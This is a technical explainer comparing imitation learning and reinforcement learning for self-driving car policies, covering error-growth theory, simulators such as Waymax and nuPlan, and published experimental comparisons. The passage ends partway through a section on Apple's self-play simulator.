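# Reinforcement learning and imitation learning as driving policies: what each learns, how each fails, and why verifying them is hard

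## What a driving policy is and the two ways to train one

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses how the car moves. Formally, it is a function that maps what the car observes to what the car does next, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. There are two main ways to train it. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded driving by human experts. In reinforcement learning, the network drives by trial and error, nearly always in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher numerical score. The best-known commercial systems combine both methods, so outsiders can infer little from the training method alone about how a car will handle a long drive or human traffic.

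In an unprotected left turn, the car that the policy controls, called the ego vehicle, has a green light but no green arrow and has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. The simulator *Waymax*, from the robotaxi company Waymo and Google DeepMind (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), represents such a scene as the position, heading, velocity and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colours of the traffic lights, a set of points that trace the lanes and road edges, and the routes that the ego vehicle could legally follow. From this it computes an observation, which gives the other vehicles' positions relative to the ego vehicle and only the nearby part of the map. The policy returns an action, for example an acceleration and a steering curvature, and a tenth of a second later it receives a new observation. Other policies return a planned path for the next few seconds, which a separate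 controller then follows.

A privileged planner is a policy that receives the true positions of everything around it. A real car has only data from its cameras and, in some designs, lidar and radar. An end-to-end model is a single trained model that maps sensor data to planned motion.

### The two objectives

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats driving as a prediction problem: given what the expert observed, predict what the expert did. The training algorithm looks for the network parameters θ that solve

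$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $a_i$ is the expert's action at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that action. In words, the algorithm makes the expert's choices as likely as possible, averaged over the situations in which the expert happened to be. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective more generally, as the minimum of any loss that measures the gap between the network's output and the expert's. The usual losses fit the formula above. Cross-entropy on discrete actions is the same quantity with its sign reversed, and squared error on a planned path corresponds to a bell curve of fixed width around the network's best guess.

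The choice of loss affects what a cloned policy does at the junction. Suppose half of the recorded drivers went through a four-second gap and half waited. A network that can output only one action minimizes its squared error by averaging the two and rolling slowly into the oncoming lane, which none of the drivers did. A network that assigns probabilities to many separate actions can represent both choices. Fu and colleagues got their best cloned policy from discrete actions, and they suspect that this is why.

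The formula does not depend on what happens after the action. Yang and colleagues point out that two planned paths can be equally far from the expert's path, and so receive the same loss, even when one of them includes needless hard braking.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's action with a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of driving. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

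where τ is a rollout, a stretch of driving that the policy itself produces, $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation runs over situations that the policy's own actions bring about. If the policy pulls out too early and a crash follows three seconds later, the penalty for the crash flows back to the decision to pull out. How strongly depends on γ. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 leaves about 74% of the penalty after three seconds, and γ = 0.9 leaves about 4%. Many algorithms also train a value network, which predicts the future reward from a given situation, so that they can judge an action without waiting for the whole rollout.

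Imitation learning mainly needs demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in practice needs a simulator, because the policy has to crash thousands of times, and a reward that somebody has to write or learn. Writing one is harder than it looks. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues used a deliberately simple reward that subtracted one for every step in a collision and one for every step off the road. A car that stays stopped forever would earn zero, the highest possible total. Practical rewards therefore add terms for progress, smoothness and distance from other vehicles. Yang and colleagues find that such fixed rules need little computation and are easy to reproduce, but often fail to capture interactions, such as whether a driver yields at the right moment.

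### Open loop and closed loop

Behaviour cloning trains in open loop. The network proposes an action for a recorded observation, but that action has no effect on the next observation, which also comes from the recording. On the road, the network drives in closed loop, so its actions affect what the cameras record next. If the car starts its turn half a metre too wide, the next image shows the road from that position, and the training recordings may contain nothing like it. This mismatch between the situations in training and those on the road is called distribution shift. A network tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, so the next error is likely to be larger. This process is called compounding error, and theorists have put bounds on how fast the error can grow with the length of a drive.

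Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a network trained only on accurate driving may not learn to recover from mistakes. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser scan and returned a steering direction. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and it steered a converted Chevrolet van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. He hoped to train it next on a human driver's steering, but warned in *ALVINN* (1988) that the network would also need to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his solution. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction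 for each copy. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

Shifted images are an early example of what researchers now call closed-loop training, broadly defined as any method that exposes a policy to the consequences of its errors. Karkus, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, sort these methods along three axes. The first is where the actions come from. The policy can drive by itself, or engineers can perturb recorded demonstrations, as Pomerleau did. The second is where the world's response comes from, which may be real driving, a simulator, or a learned model that generates video or a compressed description of the scene. The third is the training objective, which may be imitation, reinforcement or a combination.

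The taxonomy separates the training objective from the source of the training situations. People often conflate the two when comparing methods. An experiment that compares plain behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning changes both, so if the cloned policy drifts off the road, the cause may be open-loop training rather than imitation itself.

Closed-loop imitation separates the two. In the classic version, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the policy drives, an expert labels the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. If the policy has crept too far into the junction, the expert labels the right action from that position. DAgger needs an expert who is available to label new situations. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) distinguishes it from the closed-loop imitation methods that researchers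 use when they have only recordings of the expert's driving. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) needs no new labels. It lets the policy drive in simulation with some guidance, then uses the policy's own rollouts as new demonstrations.

### Self-play, offline learning and mixtures

Reinforcement learning in traffic also needs something to control the other cars. In self-play, copies of the same policy control them all, so the oncoming driver in the left turn learns alongside the one who is turning. This supplies endless interaction without any human data, and researchers have begun to extend it from privileged planners to models that work from sensor data, as in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). The risk is that the copies settle on a convention about who goes first that no human driver shares. Human-regularised self-play counters this with a penalty for departing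 from a policy cloned from human driving:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BC}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's choice of actions differs from that of the cloned policy $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very large λ keeps the policy close to the cloned one.

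Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of driving, with a reward for every step, instead of a simulator. The algorithm searches for a policy that would have received more reward than the drivers in the log. It has no evidence about actions that none of those drivers took and can easily overestimate their value, so practical methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

Training today usually has two stages. Imitation learning first produces a competent policy, then reinforcement learning or a related method refines it. Yang and colleagues call this refinement post-training. They count three other families of methods besides reinforcement learning: distillation, in which a stronger teacher supplies the targets; training on pairs of manoeuvres of which one is preferable; and selection among the policy's proposals while the car drives, which leaves the network unchanged.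 The reinforcement learning stage usually still includes some imitation. *RAD* (2025) trains an end-to-end policy in a photorealistic reconstruction of real streets and keeps an imitation term in the objective because free exploration made the driving jerky and unlike a human's.

### The test beds

Researchers compare policies on a few public simulators. One is CARLA, an artificial world with towns, buildings and vehicles, where users choose the sensors and the weather. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and compared a conventional modular system, a network trained by imitation and a network trained by reinforcement learning. CARLA renders camera images, so it can test end-to-end models, but its streets and traffic are not taken from recordings of real ones.

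nuPlan starts from real driving. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recorded 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and sorted the scenes into 73 types. They left out heavy rain and night. The benchmark sets three tasks, which go back to *NuPlan* (2021). In the open-loop task the score depends only on how closely the planned path matches the human's. In the two closed-loop tasks the plan moves the ego vehicle, and the other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react.

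The closed-loop score for a scene is a weighted average of four graded items, multiplied by four factors between 0 and 1. The graded items are the margin in seconds before a collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). The multipliers cover at-fault collisions (those the ego vehicle caused, by a stated rule), leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. A serious at-fault collision therefore reduces the score for the whole scene to zero, while the worst possible comfort lowers it by at most an eighth of the maximum.

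Waymax takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how 20-second segments with interactions between road users were found in recordings and cut into 9.1-second scenes, sampled ten times a second. The simulator uses the first second to set up the scene and then hands over control. Waymax runs on graphics processors and handles thousands of steps a second, which suits reinforcement learning. But the remaining eight seconds of a scene are only long enough for one left turn, so an error that takes ten minutes of driving to build up will never appear.

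The result of a simulation depends on how the other road users behave. Suppose the human in the recording waited to turn at a junction, but the policy goes. Under log replay, the oncoming car repeats its recorded movement and hits the side of the ego vehicle, whether or not a real driver would have had time to brake. Both nuPlan and Waymax offer an alternative, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and from the distance and closing speed to whatever is directly ahead. Under IDM, the oncoming car brakes once the ego vehicle is in front of it, but it doesn't anticipate the turn or steer around the ego vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues apply IDM only to vehicles and replay pedestrians and cyclists from the log. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) classifies log replay as open-loop simulation,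 whereas nuPlan classifies it as closed-loop if the policy moves its own car.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how lifelike IDM traffic is by running the same planner in eight-second simulations of hard nuPlan scenes with different kinds of traffic. IDM vehicles never left the road, but the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33%, compared with 1.53% under log replay and 1.45% with traffic from a model the team had trained on real driving. The paper attributes the difference to late reactions, since an IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it. The gap is under one percentage point and comes from a single planner, so it is modest evidence. IDM traffic also showed much less variety of movement than the recordings, which affects whether a good score means that a policy can handle people.

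### What the companies disclose

Waymo and Tesla both describe combining imitation and reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data and now has far more mileage from its own driverless cars. Waymo trains its policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a separate model, the Critic, judges the driving. In a slower loop, the Critic flags poor driving by the real fleet, and the company generates better alternatives to use as training data. This resembles imitation of a corrected version of the car's own driving. On the road, a separate run-time monitor checks each planned movement against physical limits and traffic law and can override it. Waymo calls this layer independent but also lists reinforcement learning among the techniques in it, so the check is itself partly learned.

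Tesla's *Article 39* page, which explains why its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised) conflicts with an international regulation, describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, which Electrek reproduced in April 2026, add an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. The fuller text in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* mentions new rewards for proactive safety around small animals and training on difficult traffic-light cases from customers' cars. Neither company's account gives the reward function or the weight of imitation in the final policy. A crash rate from either fleet therefore measures the whole system, including its sensors, and cannot be attributed to a particular training method.

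## Theory: how errors grow over a long drive

A fleet's crash rate reflects everything in the car, but theory can isolate the effect of the training method. Theorists study how much worse a trained policy does than the expert over a drive of T decisions, and how fast that gap grows with T, which they call the horizon. At ten decisions a second, a nine-second test has a horizon of 90 and a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000. For behaviour cloning, published results range from no growth to exponential growth because they rest on different assumptions, several of which fit driving badly.

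### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the classic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step of a drive has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. The expert, π*, always does the same thing in the same situation. The clone, π̂, disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits. Behaviour cloning trains the clone to make ε small.

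Until its first disagreement the clone has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first disagreement falls on any particular step is therefore at most ε. After that, the clone may be somewhere that the recordings never show. The proof takes the worst case, in which every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1, and the sum over all steps is

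$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The looser form, T²ε, also holds when ε is only an average over the drive and the mistakes bunch together at the start.

If ε = 0.0001, or one disagreement in every 10,000 decisions, the bound for the nine-second test is 90² × 0.0001 = 0.81 bad steps. For the ten-minute drive it is 6,000² × 0.0001 = 3,600 bad steps, which is 60% of the drive. The bound grows by a factor of about 4,444 even though the drive is only about 67 times longer than the test. Beyond 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, T²ε exceeds T, the total number of steps, so the bound is uninformative.

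These are worst cases, and a real clone should do much better, because a car that drifts ten centimetres usually drifts back. Even for a car that never recovers, the bound is too high if mistakes come at a steady rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the sum for that case, which comes to about 1,490 bad steps for the ten-minute drive and 0.41 for the nine-second test. About 55% of the ten-minute drives would contain no mistakes, and the rest would average about 3,300 bad steps each.

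Some problems do reach the quadratic rate. An example needs only three situations: a junction, the right road, and a wrong road that the expert never takes. If the clone turns wrongly with a small probability and never finds its way back, its total error grows with T². Rajaraman and colleagues object that this example shows little about cloning as a method, because it assumes that the clone errs at the junction. A clone trained on a single expert drive through that junction would make no mistakes.

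### Training on the learner's own situations

DAgger, in which the learner drives and the expert labels the situations it reaches, changes where the errors are counted. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let ε be the rate of disagreement in the learner's own situations. Their proof uses a series of hybrid drivers. The first hybrid is the expert alone, the next lets the learner take one step before the expert takes over, the next lets it take two, and so on up to the learner alone. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one action. If the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε, the extra cost is at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert drives from then on. The series has T such changes, so

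$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If the expert can undo any mistake within one second, u is 10, and the bound for the ten-minute drive falls from 3,600 bad steps to 6. For the nine-second test it falls to 0.09.

The constant u measures recoverability. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes from a lecture by Bagnell, compares a walker on a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep one time in ten, but only the first can recover. In driving, a small drift on an empty road is easy to correct, while pulling out in front of a lorry can cause a crash that ends the drive. Because u is a maximum over every possible action, and in traffic some action would nearly always cause a crash, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again. However, the proof counts only the mistakes the policy actually makes, so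 a policy whose errors are all small can stay near the linear rate.

DAgger's ε also differs from the clone's. Training runs for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and each round adds the new situations to one pool. The theorem guarantees that at least one policy from these rounds does nearly as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy could do across the whole pool. The pool contains odd positions the expert never visits, so a network may fit it less well than it fits clean recordings.

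Other forms of closed-loop imitation have a similar advantage. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the second network cannot. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that this method's gap grows linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, while the gap for behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. On three simulated locomotion tasks, cloning fell behind as the horizon grew when there were only three expert demonstrations, but it was competitive when there were many. The slower growth comes from training in the situations the learner itself reaches, and it does not require a hand-written reward function.

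### Is quadratic growth unavoidable?

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the T² without extra assumptions. They studied problems with a finite list of S situations and n recorded drives. A clone goes wrong only in situations missing from the recordings, so its error rate is about S/n and its gap is at most about ST²/n. They proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that drives for itself and asks the expert for advice along the way. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a situation it has never met, or where each action leads, and in the worst case it can't recover from a wrong action there.

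This is compatible with the DAgger result, because mistakes in the harsh problem are irrecoverable and u is then about as large as T. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole drives never needs more data than cloning, even when mistakes are irrecoverable.

A learner that knows the dynamics, meaning where each action leads, can break the barrier. Rajaraman and colleagues show that such a learner can keep the gap to about the smaller of T√(S/n) and ST^1.5/n. A perfect simulator would supply this knowledge, so the result is a theoretical argument for closed-loop training even when the objective is imitation.

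Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about plain cloning. They analysed the logarithmic loss, the same quantity that appears in the usual cloning objective. The argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always acts the same way. Take a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, and suppose that one candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere in a drive with probability p. The chance that it nevertheless matches all n recorded drives is (1−p)ⁿ. With enough recordings, almost every candidate whose p is well above log|Π|/n fails to match at least one of them. So the clone makes a mistake of any kind in a whole drive with probability of at most about log|Π|/n, however long the drive is. If the total reward for a drive lies between 0 and R, then

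$$\text{gap} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If only a crash matters and it ends the drive, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon T. If every step can gain or lose a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

Foster and colleagues' result is consistent with T²ε. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the drive gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded drives fixed, so longer recordings give more chances to rule out a wrong candidate. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game by cloning policies trained with reinforcement learning. The gap between the clone and the original policy did not grow with the horizon in either test.

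Their result needs three conditions: the candidate policies must include the expert's own, the same policy must apply at every step, and the set of candidates must not be too rich. The first may matter most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies from an expert in partially observable tasks and found that cloning depended strongly on the horizon, while DAgger depended on it less. The paper contrasts this with the experiments by Foster and colleagues, in which the learner could represent the expert exactly, and suggests that a learner's inability to represent the expert may contribute more to error growth than a shortage of data.

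### Continuous steering

All of these bounds count disagreements, which suits a choice between a few separate actions, but steering angle and acceleration are continuous. A clone that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steers 2.00 counts as disagreeing, so ε is effectively 1 and T²ε is meaningless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure the size of errors instead of their frequency, and prove a much more pessimistic result.

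They begin with conditions that sound safe. The system is exponentially stable, which means that a deviation of size d shrinks to at most Cρᵗd after t steps, for some constants C and ρ < 1. It is stable both by itself and with the expert in control. Even so, for some problems of this kind, any algorithm that learns only from expert data and returns a smooth, simple policy makes errors in execution of at least a constant times

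$$1.05^{\,T} \times (\text{the achievable error on the expert's data})$$

until they reach a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At T = 90 the factor is about 81. An error of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.008 in a nine-second test, and would pass 1 after about 19 seconds if there were no ceiling. The figure of 1.05 belongs to their construction and has nothing to do with cars. It does illustrate how a short test can miss this kind of growth.

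The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but respond differently to a deviation that the demonstrations never contain. Let a be the strength of the clone's response to that deviation. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 + μ + a in the first system and by −(1 − μ/4) + a in the second, where μ is a small positive number. These multipliers differ by more than 2, so for any a, at least one has magnitude greater than 1, and the deviation grows in that system. Each expert knows which system it is in, which the clone cannot determine.

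Offline reinforcement learning can also suffer exponential error growth because it too learns from a fixed log. Rounding the steering angle to a list of discrete values doesn't solve the problem, since the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. When the system is unstable without the expert, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. But if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path, plain cloning avoids it.

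According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), two common practices in robotics address the two cases. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another observation. If the system is stable by itself, each chunk gives deviations time to die out, and a fairly short chunk keeps the execution error within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task. This guarantee does not hold if the policy predicts several actions but replans after the first.

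For systems that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's controls in some demonstrations and record the controls the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small disturbances. The expert provides all the data in one round, without the later rounds of labelling that DAgger needs. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because noisy ones alone would shift the whole path.

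Later experiments cast doubt on how much of chunking's practical success comes from stability. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking, or better, so chunking's benefit did not come from making fewer decisions. Part of the benefit came from the delay, which reduces the effect of the policy's own recent errors, and part came from a chunked policy behaving like an average of many policies with different delays.

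Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by altering one action slightly and measuring whether the deviation grew or shrank over the next steps. Most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage, and replanning at every step seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. The tasks used robot arms, and a car may behave differently, but the study shows that researchers can measure the stability that the theorems assume.

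### Which assumptions fit driving

A driving network applies the same function in the first minute and the tenth, so it meets Foster and colleagues' condition that one policy applies at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic lower bound is therefore too pessimistic for driving, because that bound allows the expert to follow a different rule at each step.

The condition that the learner can represent the expert is much more doubtful. A human driver may slow down because a child ran behind a parked van ten seconds ago, while the policy may observe only the last second. Human recordings also mix many drivers. For experts who act randomly, Foster and colleagues show that error can again grow quadratically when every step counts towards the reward, unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. The delays that Lazzati and colleagues measured are further evidence against a simple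 expert, because human actions in their data were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier.

Foster and colleagues define n as the number of complete drives, so the same hours of data give a smaller n when the drives are longer. The 1,282 hours of recordings in nuPlan would make about 513,000 nine-second drives but only about 7,700 ten-minute drives. For a fixed number of hours, even the bound that doesn't contain T gets worse in proportion to the length of the drive.

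A car that replays a fixed sequence of steering commands is not exponentially stable. With a heading error of one degree at 15 metres per second, it drifts about 26 centimetres further off course every second without correcting. The error grows steadily, far more slowly than in the exponential examples, but this still violates the stability assumption behind chunking. A controller that tracks a path fixed to the road can restore stability around that path, but it cannot make other drivers predictable. At the same speed, a car that executed one-second chunks would travel 15 metres before it could respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Planners that output several seconds of path and replan ten times a second are safer in traffic, but the theorem does not cover them.

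Human drivers recover from small disturbances, so driving seems closer to meeting the conditions for exploratory data, at least for keeping a lane. Shifted camera images, which Pomerleau used, and perturbed demonstrations in a simulator are safer ways to get similar data than adding random steering noise on a public road. The vehicle's physics are also well understood, which removes one of the unknowns that the exponential lower bounds depend on, but how a cyclist or an oncoming driver will respond remains unknown.

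Neither extreme is therefore likely for ordinary lane keeping, where errors are small and recoverable. The unfavourable bounds matter more at busy junctions, where a single error can be irreversible and the recordings contain few recoveries. Simulator experiments can measure the size of the gap in practice. A low ε on recordings may also come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the expert's action but are not the reason for it.

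### The bound for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy that drifts off course in training also gets experience of coming back. But all of this happens in a simulator, and so does any guarantee about the reward. Xu and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's value in a learned simulator and its value in the real environment:

$$\left|V^{\text{real}}_\pi - V^{\text{sim}}_\pi\right| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

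Here R_max is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε_m is the simulator's error in predicting the next moment, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the situations in its training data. The term ε_π is the largest divergence between the policy under test and the policy that collected those data, which would be the human drivers' policy for a driving simulator built from recordings.

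Both terms grow with the square of the effective horizon, just as the clone's error does. To keep the first term below a tenth of the largest possible value, ε_m has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for an effective horizon of ten seconds (γ = 0.99 at ten steps a second) and below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one of ten minutes. The bound gives no guarantee for a hand-written traffic model such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which predicts one exact acceleration for each vehicle, because the divergence is infinite if real drivers ever do anything else. The bound again describes the worst case, but in the *nuPlan-R* comparison the choice of traffic model changed the planner's collision rate by less than one percentage point.

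The second term explains why free exploration is risky. A simulator trained on human driving has little data on what happens when a car forces its way into a gap that no human would take, and reinforcement learning may find that doing so earns a high reward in the simulator. Human-regularised self-play penalizes much the same divergence from human driving, but it averages over situations, while the bound uses the maximum. The penalty can therefore be small even if the policy departs sharply from human driving in a few rare situations.

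Xu and colleagues also show that the first term grows only linearly with the effective horizon if adversarial training matches the simulator's whole distribution of situations to the real one, instead of matching one step at a time. The second term remains quadratic. On three simulated locomotion tasks, with 20 recorded trajectories for training, adversarial training gave smaller errors than one-step prediction.

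### Constants and rewards

An engineer would need numbers for real traffic to turn any of these formulas into a prediction about a car, and the theorems do not provide them. The rate ε depends on which situations the recordings contain, u varies from one junction to the next, and calculating ε_m requires the true probabilities of what other road users will do. Even a quantity that looks countable, such as the size of Π, can give a useless bound. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters has about e^(220 million) possible settings. If Π contained all of them, the bound of Foster and colleagues would need more than 220 million complete drives before it could rule out certain failure. What such a network learns may be far less complex than this count implies, but the formula does not account for this.

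Reinforcement learning also needs a correct reward. The bound of Ross and Bagnell for imitation holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, even one that nobody has written down, because it compares the clone only with the expert. If the expert tailgates, so will a perfect clone. The bound for reinforcement learning concerns one particular reward, and Xu and colleagues assume that the true one is available. They note that a learner could otherwise estimate it from examples, but someone would have to score those examples correctly for things like yielding politely. A perfect simulator would not fix a wrong reward. A car that never moves earns the top score under the simple Waymax reward, and it would be just as optimal under that reward on a real road.

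## Simulator experiments: imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Theorists can bound how badly a policy might do, but measuring a particular policy's failure rate takes an experiment. Simulators let researchers run several policies through the same scenes. Most published comparisons favour policies trained with a reward, often combined with imitation. The advantage varies widely, and much of the variation comes from the choice of scenes, the simulated traffic and the quality of the cloned policy used for comparison.

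### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, ran an early large comparison at Waymo. They took more than 100,000 miles of driving that a fleet of vehicles had recorded in San Francisco, cut it into ten-second segments and trained four kinds of policy. BC is a behaviour clone. MGAIL is a form of adversarial imitation in which the policy drives in closed loop. SAC (soft actor-critic) is reinforcement learning alone. BC-SAC adds the cloning objective to the reinforcement learning one:

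$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

Here D is the set of recordings and λ is the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but only the reward guides it in positions that no recording covers. The reward penalised the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge.

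A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of the company's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table gives results for policies that trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within ten seconds, and progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded vehicle's.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
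|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The headline result is that BC-SAC, which combines imitation with a reward, had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments. It had 55% fewer than the plain clone. MGAIL, which trains in closed loop without a hand-written reward, had 27% fewer failures than the clone.

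BC-SAC's advantage on hard segments disappeared on the full range of segments. MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. MGAIL also covered more distance. A car that covers less distance meets fewer hazards, so some of BC-SAC's safety on hard segments may come from driving slowly. The reward had no term for progress, and when Lu and colleagues added a small one, the policy drove noticeably further without becoming much less safe.

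The choice of training data mattered about as much as the choice of method. A clone trained on all the recordings failed in 9.74% of the hardest segments, while a clone trained only on the hardest tenth failed in 5.79%, a 41% reduction without any reward. If a study trained its reinforcement learning policy on difficult scenes and its clone on ordinary ones, the effect of the data could easily look like a difference between the methods.

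Reinforcement learning alone produced jerky driving. SAC chose extreme steering and acceleration values much more often than the recorded drivers, which led to swerves and abrupt speed changes. In one scene it slowed down inside a junction and a vehicle hit it from behind. The other road users followed log replay, repeating their recorded movements, so that vehicle could not brake in response. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL by hand. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the MGAIL failures, a replayed road user ran into the policy's car after it had departed from the recorded path. Some real drivers would have avoided those collisions, so log replay probably exaggerates BC-SAC's failure rate.

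BC-SAC's training also gave little weight to events more than a few seconds ahead. Its discount factor was 0.92, so at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a crash penalty keeps 29% of its weight after one second and about 2% after three. Such a policy can learn to steer around an open car door, but the discounted reward barely trains it to prepare for a merge ten seconds away.

### Self-play without human data

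Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no human data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator at Apple, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, on eight synthetic maps that the software randomly stretches, shears and mirrors. A single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. One training run covers 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The discount factor is 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds, so a penalty one minute ahead keeps 82% of its weight.

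Each simulated road user gets random reward weights, which set its penalties for collisions, running red lights, hard braking and being off-centre in its lane. The network observes the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others. A careful driver therefore has to cope with neighbours that may run a red light, without knowing in advance which ones will. Up to 5% of the road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. After training, engineers can choose a cautious driving style by setting the weights, with no further learning.

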